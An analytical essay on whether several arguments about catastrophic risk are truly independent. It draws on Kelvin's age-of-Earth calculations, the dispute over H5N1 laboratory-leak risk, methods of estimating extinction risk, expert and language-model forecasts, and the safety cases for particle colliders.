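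Perry had also suggested that hot rock might conduct heat better than cold rock. Kelvin addressed this suggestion in part of his reply, published in Scientific American as *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, and noted that Perry had since corrected his mathematics and now extended Kelvin's estimate by less. Laboratory measurements could help to settle whether hot rock conducts heat better, but not whether rock flows over a billion years.

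The rigid interior was a far more serious error than the missing radioactive heat. When England and colleagues added that heat to Kelvin's equations, it increased the flow of heat through the surface by only a few milliwatts per square metre during the first billion years, compared with the 40 to 80 that a model of the Earth has to explain. (The same three researchers wrote the American Scientist article that makes this point, so the two publications are not independent support for it.)

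Geologists and physicists each had part of the knowledge needed to correct the Earth calculation. Many geologists already accepted that the interior was fluid enough for the crust to float on it, but few understood the mathematics of heat. Kelvin understood the mathematics but rejected the idea of a fluid interior. England and colleagues suggest that geologists may have dismissed his exchange with Perry as an incomprehensible quarrel among physicists.

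### A factor of forty million

In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza and some other viruses more dangerous. Lipsitch and Inglesby, who study epidemics and health security, supported the pause, but Fouchier opposed it. His laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam had produced a strain of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets.

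Both sides used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then spreads. Lipsitch and Inglesby found four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years of work at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, a rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year. They put the chance of worldwide spread from such an infection at 5% to 60%, and so estimated that each laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic. Fouchier calculated that at Erasmus, where ten people had access, an infection would spread beyond the infected worker less than once in 33 billion years.

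Beard and colleagues describe the gap as more than seven orders of magnitude. Expressed per laboratory per year, it is a factor of about 40 million, which comes from these changes:

| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only viruses: fewer than one infection instead of four | 4 | US accident record |
| Ten people with access instead of an average of 34 | 3.4 | Headcount |
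| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination | 2.9 | Studies of healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Studies of influenza patients and contacts |
| Infected workers shed less virus | 100 | Assumption informed by studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | About 100 contacts reduced to one at most |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not humans | 2 | Assumption |

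The headcount is the only factor that someone could establish just by visiting Erasmus. Fouchier is right that an American average leaves out the laboratory's cabinets, vaccinations and quarantine rule. But a visitor could confirm that these precautions exist and still not know whether the cabinets and training cut infections tenfold or twofold. Fouchier acknowledges that the size of this effect is unknown and assumes it is at least tenfold.

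In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) call that factor arbitrary, though they agree that the precautions deserve some credit. They also object to counting vaccines and drugs as further reductions, because workers in many of the laboratories behind the 0.2% figure already had such protection. They think vaccines and prompt treatment would reduce the virus that an infected worker sheds by a factor of five to eight, not a hundred.

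Counting only viral infections is reasonable in principle, but having seen none is weak evidence that they are very rare. Lipsitch and Inglesby apply a standard statistical rule by which no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15% a year. That is not much lower than their original 0.2%. The estimate also depends on which record is used. At the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, three infections occurred in 634,500 hours of work, or roughly 1% per full-time worker per year. This is several hundred times Fouchier's starting rate, which counts everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, however little time they spend there.

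Several of the factors also depend on someone noticing the exposure. A worker who doesn't know about it won't take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine. In Fouchier's calculation, these measures together divide the risk by 500. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, they divide it by only about ten, and his final figure rises about fiftyfold. He argues that the electronic monitoring at Erasmus makes unnoticed exposures unlikely, but Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a review in which investigators could not assign a direct cause to most laboratory infections.

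The precautions also protect people only where they are in force. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they believed it was harmless. The recipients had no reason to take the same precautions.

Two key terms changed meaning during the dispute. Lipsitch and Inglesby used 5% to 60% for the chance that an infection spreads around the world. Fouchier calls the same range the probability of "onward transmission", which could mean that a worker infects one other person. The meaning of "transmissible" is even less clear. Researchers had justified the ferret experiments as a way to learn which viruses might spread between humans, but Fouchier's estimate relies partly on the viruses being adapted to ferrets rather than humans. He replies that animal experiments can teach scientists how transmission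 works even if they have to validate the results before applying them to humans. That is a fair defence of the research as basic science, but it is less helpful to health officials who want to use the mutations found in ferrets as a warning of the next pandemic.

Another estimate is much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that put the annual chance that an accident in this kind of research would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% for the whole United States. Even to reach the lower figure, the country would need more than 600,000 laboratories, each with the highest risk Fouchier estimated for Erasmus.

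The risk at Erasmus may well have been far below the American average, but nothing in the dispute justifies confidence in a figure of once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite Ord and colleagues on the chance that a model is wrong. If Fouchier's reasoning had only a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case were the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, the total risk would be about one in a million per year, more than 30,000 times his highest estimate.

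### Which assumptions matter

Every argument makes more assumptions than anyone could list, so pointing one out proves nothing. An assumption threatens a whole set of arguments only if they all share it, it is doubtful, and their conclusions would change substantially without it.

Both of Kelvin's calculations would fail without the conservation of energy, but nobody had a good reason to doubt it. Both also assumed that there was no undiscovered source of energy, which was doubtful but made little difference to the Earth calculation. The assumption that the Earth's interior was rigid was doubtful and decisive for the Earth calculation, but the Sun calculation didn't need it. No single assumption was shared, doubtful and decisive for both calculations, so checking for shared assumptions would not have been enough to correct Kelvin. Somebody also needed to check each argument separately.

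Both sides in the influenza dispute used the same record of American accidents. If laboratories reported only one infection in ten, both estimates would be ten times too low, but they would still differ by the same factor. Both estimates also leave out deliberate misuse, which Gryphon Scientific judged about as serious as accidents, so including it would roughly double the estimated risk. Neither problem explains the dispute, but agreement between the two sides would not have been evidence against either one.

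People who share a context may be unable to tell which of its assumptions are doubtful. Kelvin had measurements showing that the Earth was rigid, so he probably would not have listed rigidity as a weak point. It is often easier to ask under what conditions anyone has tested a premise, and whether the case at hand falls within them. Tidal measurements had tested the Earth's rigidity only over hours, but Kelvin assumed that it held for a hundred million years.

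## Methods for estimating extinction risk and what each takes for granted

The two influenza estimates are among 67 quantified claims, about 13 kinds of hazard, that Beard and colleagues collected to compare the methods behind them. Some claims concern extinction, others the collapse of civilisation or a lesser catastrophe. The collection also provides a test of Landry's complaint that nearly all risk assessments share one argument form.

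Researchers have estimated extinction risk by extrapolating from past eruptions, multiplying chains of probabilities, drawing fault trees, adapting climate models, reasoning from humanity's place in history and asking experts for their opinions. The methods used for a single hazard can be less varied, because researchers tend to choose a method to suit the hazard. About 45% of the sources in the collection relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, including every source about AI.

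The survey doesn't settle the stronger half of Landry's complaint, because Beard and colleagues classified the claims by method rather than by background assumption. Two claims with different methods can rely on the same accident record. The claims may also be less independent than they look, since researchers in this field often repeat poor estimates when better ones exist. A reader has to look at how each method produces its estimate to see which methods could fail together.

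### Ten methods, rated

Beard and colleagues rated each method on four criteria. Rigour is how well the method uses the limited evidence, and uncertainty is how well it handles and reports what is unknown. Accessibility is how easily a small research group can apply it, and utility is how much it helps people choose policies or explain the risk to others.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
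|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments from our place in history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
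| Weighted surveys | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

These ratings are themselves informal expert judgements. The three methods rated high for accessibility all score low/medium or worse for rigour, so the easiest estimates to produce probably deserve the least trust. None of the criteria covers whether two methods would fail together.

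### Our place in history and the historical record

The doomsday argument needs no evidence about any particular danger. In Richard Gott's version, we have no reason to think that we live at a special moment, so there is only a 2.5% chance that we live in the last 2.5% of human history. If humanity is 200,000 years old and has used up 97.5% of its time, it has 200,000 / 39, or about 5,100, years left. The chance that humanity ends within 5,100 years is therefore about 2.5%. By the same reasoning, the chance that it ends within t years is:

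P = t / (200,000 + t)

For the next century, this gives a 0.05% chance of extinction. But we could treat ourselves as randomly chosen people instead of treating the present as a randomly chosen time. If 100 billion people have been born and the next century would add 13 billion, the chance becomes 13 / 113, or about 12%. Another published version of the argument gives 20%.

The doomsday argument fails if we are not a random sample of human history, and even philosophers who accept that assumption disagree about what to sample. Beard and colleagues think the argument can still suggest a starting probability, which matters more when there is little evidence to update it. Errors about viruses or volcanoes can't affect the argument because it uses no facts about them. It is probably the most independent of these methods and also one of the weakest.

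Extrapolation from past frequency is more conventional. A geologist counts the eruptions above a certain size and divides by the number of years in the record to get an annual probability. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate that eruptions as large as the one at Toba 74,000 years ago happen between once in 60,000 years and once in 6 million. That hundredfold range covers only how often such eruptions happen, and volcanologists doubt that one would kill everyone.

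Extrapolating from past events assumes that the future will resemble the past and that the record is complete. A short record can miss a rare event. If an asteroid of some size has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a 67% chance of no impact in a century, and someone who relied on the record alone might conclude that the danger was negligible. The risk analyst Gordon Woo recommends counting near misses as well, but they can't fully correct for the absence of human extinctions from any record, which researchers call the anthropic shadow.

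Risk can also rise or fall as conditions change. Laboratories have become safer over time, as Fouchier pointed out, but air travel, huge cities and factory farms may have made natural pandemics more dangerous than we would expect from past ones.

### Chains, trees and large models

An assessor can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event by breaking it into steps that have precedents. The engineer Martin Hellman estimated the chance that a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of four successive events. Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier events. Leaders are more likely to misread a warning during a crisis than on an ordinary day, so using a figure from ordinary days would make the product too low.

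If each of four probabilities could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, their product could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.0625, a 625-fold range. Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying the ends of the ranges exaggerates the uncertainty, because all four figures are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Their warning holds if the errors are independent, but one person usually chooses all four figures, and a pessimist may set each one too high. Hellman acknowledged selecting his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist, which would tend to lower several of his figures. The influenza dispute shows that estimates can differ widely even when they use the same chain of steps.

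A chain describes one route to catastrophe, whereas a fault tree can include many. The analyst starts with the disaster at the top and works backwards, joining causes with "and" where all of them are necessary and with "or" where any one is enough. Researchers have used a fault tree to estimate the risk of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia.

A fault tree's estimate depends on how complete its list of causes is, and it can badly mislead if the analyst treats related causes as independent. Suppose a false alarm goes uncorrected only if two backup checks fail, each with a 1% chance. Multiplying gives 1 in 10,000. But if the checks share a power supply that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and both stop when it does, the true figure is about 11 in 10,000. An analyst can add the power supply to the diagram, but only after noticing that the checks share it. Bayesian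 networks handle such dependencies better, but they need a probability for every connection, and when there is little evidence, the modeler's starting guesses can largely determine the result. When Beard and colleagues published their survey, nobody had applied a Bayesian network directly to existential risk.

Large-scale models get the best ratings overall. Specialists have adapted climate models to estimate the chance of catastrophic warming, astronomical models to predict asteroid impacts, and influenza models to simulate a modern version of the 1918 pandemic. They run a model many times with different plausible inputs and count how often the outcome is catastrophic. The result is useful only if the model still works under conditions far more extreme than the ones it was built for. When a few runs end in catastrophe, modelers may not know whether the risk is real or the model is faulty.

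In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block the sun and harvests would collapse. Research on it has a related difficulty, because running the models more times wouldn't settle how much soot burning cities produce. *Extinction of the human species* reports one team's estimate that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia. Another team's model predicts that nuclear exchanges would produce and spread less soot, with milder effects.

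### One expert or many

The simplest way to estimate extinction risk is for someone to make a considered judgement. Nicholas Stern chose a probability of extinction this way for his 2006 review of the economics of climate change, because the chance that nobody will be around to benefit affects how much weight to give the future. Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics in the coming century is also a personal judgement, though he read widely before making it.

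This method assumes that the person's impressions reflect the risk and not their temperament or one vivid argument. According to Beard and colleagues, a few hours of training can teach most people to report their uncertainty reliably, but few of the people who made these estimates mention having had any. Assessors could also say how much each piece of evidence contributes. For instance, an assessor might decide that human adaptability gives 30% support to humanity surviving the next thousand years and 10% to it not surviving, leaving 60% uncommitted. Critics could then reject one piece of evidence and keep the rest.

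Surveying many people can cancel out individual mistakes, but if most of them share a bias, a larger group can do worse than a small one. The same can happen when computer programs vote on an answer. Researchers often survey people at conferences, where respondents have just spent days talking to one another, which may give them similar biases.

Structured elicitation can draw out opinions that a survey would miss. In the Delphi technique, a facilitator collects estimates and reasons from a panel, circulates an anonymous summary and asks everyone to answer again. When David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural pandemic that kills a billion people, they disputed that it could ever happen. He asked for a fundamental reason why not and had them imagine what such a disease would be like. In the end only one still called it impossible, and that expert now gave a reason, that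 public health services would always stop it.

Nobody had used Delphi to quantify existential risk when Beard and colleagues wrote, but researchers have since applied it to AI. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if current trends continue. These figures are not estimates of the chance of extinction, because the risks range from fraud to AI systems that pursue unintended goals.

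When experts share their reasons between rounds, each has more information, but their second answers are less independent than their first. Some organisers give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. This weighting works in other fields, but nobody can have a track record of predicting human extinction. Prediction markets have a similar problem because traders who bet on extinction could not collect their winnings if it happened.

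The table lists the assumption most likely to ruin each method and other places where the same assumption matters.

| Method | Assumption that would ruin it if false | Where else it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Place in history | We are a random sample of human history | Estimates that use the result as a starting point |
| Past frequency | The record is complete and the future resembles it | Chains, trees and models that take their rates from the record |
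| Chain of probabilities | Each figure allows for the earlier steps having happened | Fault trees |
| Fault tree | The tree includes every important route and common cause | Chains and large-scale models |
| Large-scale model | The model still holds under extreme conditions | Curves fitted to small disasters and extended to large ones |
| Individual judgement | Impressions track the risk | Surveys, and guessed probabilities in chains and trees |
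| Structured elicitation | The experts' errors differ enough for them to correct one another | Surveys, and panels of language models |

Some methods that look different have much in common. The same person's guess could be used as a step in a chain of probabilities, a branch in a fault tree and a response in an expert survey.

### Experts who have read the same arguments

Suppose fifty experts all believe that a technology will probably cause extinction, and each believes it only because of the same published argument. If that argument fails, all fifty opinions lose their support, so a survey of these experts isn't a second line of argument. The survey still provides some evidence for the argument if the experts have looked for a flaw and found none.

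Suppose an argument has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw, and each expert who checks it has a 50% chance of noticing the flaw, independently of the others. If five experts find nothing, the chance of a flaw drops below 1%. But if half of the possible flaws come from assumptions that everyone in the field takes for granted, no expert would notice those. The chance of a flaw after five clean reviews would then still be about 11%, and a thousand more experts would barely change it.

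Experts can also have evidence of their own, such as laboratory experience or unpublished results, which makes their opinions partly a separate line of argument. One way to check this, though few surveys do it, is to ask experts whether they would change their estimates much if somebody refuted the published argument.

A large experiment in 2022 gives some indirect evidence. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) organised, brought together 169 people. Some were experts in fields relevant to these dangers, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events a year or two away. From June to October they answered questions about nuclear weapons, pandemics, AI and other subjects, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another, with money for doing so successfully. The Forecasting Research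 Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives these median forecasts for 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds in four months of discussion, and neither side materially moved the other. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were seeking evidence that confirmed their views on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

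The format may also have made it harder for participants to persuade each other. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, participants described teams of mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes and replies that took more than a week. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

If the experts had only been repeating published arguments, superforecasters who read the same arguments should have moved towards their figures. Something else must have influenced at least one group, perhaps private knowledge or different attitudes towards speculative reasoning. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. These hazards have little in common that would explain the pattern, which suggests that a general attitude to danger accounts for some of the difference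 in estimates. If it does, one person's estimates for the three hazards are not independent.

The experts were also not a random sample of their professions. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Attending a meetup doesn't mean accepting the arguments heard there, but many of these experts had probably heard the same arguments through a shared social circle.

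The wording of a question can push everyone's answers in the same direction. In a separate survey of the public, people gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when FRI asked for odds, such as 1 in a million, instead of percentages. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, most of whom had already thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even if the ratio were a thousand times smaller, the wording would still change estimates by a factor of a thousand. The effect on such participants should therefore be measured before anyone relies on very small survey figures.

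### What later forecasts have added

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by 2025. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, which means that many individual errors cancelled out.

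Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, so averaging their forecasts couldn't correct the error. On four measures of progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' long-term risk estimates, so the experts' better results on AI are little reason to trust them more about extinction.

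In a smaller project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for the near-term questions that best explained their disagreement. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Small differences in how people read the same evidence can't easily explain a gap this large.

FRI now also surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers a survey from May and June, the experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave separate estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical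 work. The median forecasts were:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures can't show whether experts have become more worried since 2022, because the tournament's medians covered every cause and weren't conditional on a scenario. But asking for two estimates makes a context assumption explicit. Two experts who report 2% and 10% might agree about the danger and disagree only about how fast AI will improve.

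Some of the remaining disagreement was about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Experts who attributed most of the total risk to AI argued that AI was becoming so involved in everything else that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. On that view, a pandemic that began with AI-assisted research would count as an AI catastrophe, and an assessor who added a separate estimate for pandemics might count it twice.

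### Language models as forecasters

Researchers now ask language models for forecasts too, and consulting several costs very little. Whether this is like consulting several experts depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they often choose the same wrong answer. One model from Google and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors, so a panel of better models may be less diverse.

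*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

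On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, which the researchers take to mean that the group "knows" the answer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the questions had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right about 98.7% of the time.

Some shared errors will occur by chance, so a fair measure needs a baseline. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and measures how often both give the same wrong answer. If the models are wrong with probabilities p and q, and their errors are independent, the expected share is:

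Expected share = h × pq / (p + q − pq)

Here h is the chance that two wrong answers match, which the researchers estimate from the other models. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and h is one in three, the expected share is about 3.7%. If h is 87%, it is about 9.7%. This baseline helps identify pairs that are unusually alike, but it hides errors that nearly all models share, because those errors raise h. These shared errors may matter more to someone choosing a panel.

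Unlike legal and scientific questions, forecasting questions have no settled answers when they are asked. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes to three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. He calculated each forecast's error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. He concludes that the three models are effectively one source with some noise.

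The correlation between the models' errors doesn't establish that they share a bias, because Spiro calculated the errors by subtracting the same outcome from every model's forecast. If two forecasters independently picked random numbers between 0 and 1 on questions where half the answers are yes, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75, since both would be too low whenever the answer was yes and too high whenever it was no. Spiro compares his result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from other research. His finding that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, is more direct evidence of a common bias.

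Spiro also compared the models' errors with those of human forecasters on the website Metaculus. Before ChatGPT appeared, people had tended to err on the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87, and he suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. The correlation is weak evidence because it rests on only five topics and became slightly negative for later questions. His suggestion is still plausible, especially for extinction, because a language model's training data probably includes the arguments the experts had read and the estimates they published. If a model gives a 6% chance of extinction, it may just be repeating the tournament's result.

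## Particle colliders, natural extinction and engineered pandemics: three cases of several arguments

The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, may be the most careful attempt yet to defend one claim about extinction with several arguments. The claim is that the machine won't create a black hole that swallows the Earth. Researchers have also used several arguments to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes and from engineered diseases, but those arguments combine quite differently.

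### Black holes: from one argument to six

According to ordinary general relativity, the gravity between two colliding protons is far too weak for the Large Hadron Collider to make a black hole. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts how two teams of theorists showed in 2001 that the Large Hadron Collider might make one if space has extra dimensions that make gravity strong at very short distances.

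CERN's 2003 safety report therefore relied on black holes evaporating. Stephen Hawking had calculated that black holes radiate energy, and a microscopic one would radiate itself away almost at once. But nobody had observed this radiation, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, explain why one might doubt that tiny black holes decay. Hawking's original derivation involves waves of such high frequency that known physics may not apply to them. Later derivations avoid these waves and reach the same result. Quantum mechanics also gives a more general reason to expect decay. An object falls apart unless some conservation law prevents it, and no such law would protect a black hole made from ordinary particles. Such a black hole should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Giddings and Mangano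 found these arguments convincing, but because the stakes were so high, they also considered what a black hole would do if the arguments were wrong and it was stable.

In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, the report that CERN commissioned to update the 2003 one, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) reach a conclusion that no longer depends on evaporation, but they still expect black holes to evaporate before they reach the walls of the detector. Johnson's statement that CERN then stopped relying on evaporation is therefore not quite right.

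Cosmic rays, particles from space, provide evidence that doesn't depend on Hawking being right. Since it formed, the Earth has survived more than 3 × 10²² strikes by cosmic rays with enough energy to match the collider. Ellis and colleagues equate this to about 100,000 complete runs of the collider's experimental programme.

But collisions in the collider can leave behind slower products than cosmic-ray collisions do. The collider smashes two beams head-on, so some of what it makes may move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, and any black hole it makes keeps going at nearly the speed of light. If that black hole had no electric charge, it could pass straight through the Earth or the Sun, so their survival doesn't show that a slow one would be harmless.

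A charged black hole would stop, because electric forces would drag on it. New black holes would usually be charged, since they would form from charged quarks. They could lose their charge by drawing particles out of the vacuum, but that process depends on nearly the same quantum principles as evaporation. A dangerous black hole would have to lose its charge without evaporating, and Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory in which this happens. The charge argument is strongest when the evaporation argument fails, because whatever prevents evaporation would probably also keep the black hole charged.

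The remaining case is a stable, uncharged black hole trapped inside the Earth. It would attract matter strongly only within a distance called the crossover radius. Beyond that, the extra dimensions stop mattering and its gravity is as weak as a speck of dust's. If the crossover radius is below about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer to grow than the Sun has left, even assuming the fastest possible growth. It would take about 100 billion years in theories with eight or more dimensions of space and time, but might take only tens of thousands of years with six.

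For the faster cases, Giddings and Mangano used white dwarfs, burnt-out stars with about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. White dwarfs are dense enough to stop even a fast, uncharged black hole, and cosmic rays hit them too. This time Giddings and Mangano chose assumptions that make the black hole grow as slowly as possible. They still found that if the crossover radius is above about 1.5 nanometres, the black hole would destroy a white dwarf in less time than known white dwarfs have existed. The argument for the slower cases works up to 20 nanometres, so the two arguments overlap. Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide another check.

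| Argument | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| Black holes would not form | Gravity stays weak at very short distances |
| They would evaporate | Quantum principles apply to black holes as expected |
| The Earth and Sun have survived | Cosmic rays make the same black holes, which stay charged |
| Growth in the Earth would be too slow | The crossover radius is small, and growth is no faster than the model's maximum |
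| White dwarfs have survived | Cosmic rays make the same black holes, the crossover radius is large, and growth is no slower than the model's minimum |
| Neutron stars have survived | Cosmic rays make the same black holes and include enough light nuclei, or neutrinos make them too |

The three astronomical arguments all assume that cosmic rays make whatever the collider makes. This is hard to doubt, since the particles are of the same kinds and the energies are at least as high. Giddings and Mangano also calculated that even in the unfavorable case where every cosmic ray is an iron nucleus, which divides its energy among 56 protons and neutrons, a white dwarf would collect more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years.

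The arguments about slow growth in the Earth and fast growth in white dwarfs share a model of how black holes swallow matter, but most errors in the model would damage only one of the arguments. If real black holes grew a thousand times more slowly than the model predicts, the survival of white dwarfs would be weaker evidence, but the Earth would also have a thousand times longer. If they grew faster, the slow-growth argument would be weaker and the evidence from white dwarfs stronger. In the model, a black hole takes about 19,000 times as long to consume the Earth as to consume a white dwarf, so one that could consume the Earth within 5 billion years would consume a white dwarf in about 260,000 years. The white dwarfs in question are at least 100 million years old. The dangerous error would be to miss an effect that slows growth in white dwarfs but not in the Earth. Radiation that pushed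 infalling matter away could do this, but Giddings and Mangano found no sign of such an effect in white dwarfs and thought it more likely in the Earth.

Johnson's earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), points out that this part of the argument depends on eight white dwarfs. The stars had to be heavy and old, with weak magnetic fields, because a strong field drains energy from cosmic rays before they hit the star. Another measurement gives a lower mass for the oldest of the eight. Neutron stars have much stronger fields, so Giddings and Mangano considered cosmic rays that strike a companion star and make uncharged black holes there, which would fly into the neutron star unhindered by its field. Unlike the white-dwarf argument, this one is weak if cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, unless neutrinos from space also make black holes.

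The arguments are more varied than the people who made them. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's report worked in its theory division, and one of them was Mangano, so the report isn't an independent check on his paper. Ellis later called the outcome of the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion". Johnson sees this as a sign that the research was aimed at a result. It might also mean that Ellis thought the cosmic-ray argument had already settled the matter, but either way he was probably not the person most likely to find a flaw. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga did argue that the danger had not been ruled out, and Johnson says that Giddings and Mangano answered only some of his points.

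The case also applies only to the energies it was made for, so Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) had to repeat the analysis in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* for a proposed machine with about seven times the energy.

### Strangelets and the luck of observers

An earlier dispute concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which opened in New York State in 2000. Critics feared that it would make strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks, which might convert ordinary matter into matter of the same kind.

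One reply was that the Moon has no atmosphere, so heavy nuclei from space have been striking its surface for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. Ellis and colleagues point out that this argument assumes that collisions between iron nuclei, which are common in cosmic rays and on the Moon, resemble the collider's collisions between gold nuclei. It also assumes that some of the fast strangelets would slow down in lunar rock without breaking up.

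Another reply considered cosmic rays that hit one another in empty space. Any strangelets from these collisions would eventually drift into newly forming stars and make them explode, and astronomers would have noticed. This argument doesn't depend on how fast the strangelets start out, but it does assume that they last long enough to reach a star. Each argument avoids a weak point of the other, but both assume that cosmic rays include enough heavy nuclei. Later collisions of copper nuclei at the New York collider supported the assumption about iron.

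The argument from exploding stars put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. This did not reassure the physicist Adrian Kent, who argued in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004) that people underestimate how serious small extinction risks are. Over ten years, this bound allows a risk of up to 2 in 100 million, or up to 120 expected deaths in a population of 6 billion, even without counting future generations. Kent accepted that the real risk might well be zero. He objected that the bound guaranteed too little, so another argument with a similar bound would not have answered him.

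Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, raised a different problem, known as observer selection. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if most planets were destroyed early, the inhabitants of the few survivors would see billions of years without a catastrophe in their past, so the Earth's survival alone is poor evidence of safety. A collision might start vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy space expands and destroys everything in its path. Observer selection is most serious for this risk because nobody could observe the bubble from a safe distance.

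Tegmark and Bostrom proposed using the date of the Earth's formation instead. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, but the Earth formed fairly late. From estimates of when planets form, they calculated that natural disasters of this kind strike less than once in a billion years, with 99.9% confidence. According to earlier work, a collider adds less than a thousandth of the natural risk, so the risk from colliders would be below one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) per year.

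Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that a fundamental error invalidates this conclusion. If some process destroys planets one at a time after they form, a planet that forms late has to survive just as long before it has inhabitants as one that forms early, so its late formation is no evidence about the danger. Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning can work for vacuum decay, which would also prevent later planets from forming, but not for a strangelet or black hole that consumes a single planet. Ord and colleagues present Tegmark and Bostrom's bound as the correction of a flaw that went unnoticed while the New York collider ran for five years. They don't discuss Kent's reply, and if he is right, the correction was also flawed.

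The evidence from white dwarfs largely avoids observer selection, because if black holes were consuming distant stars, we would still be here to see the explosions.

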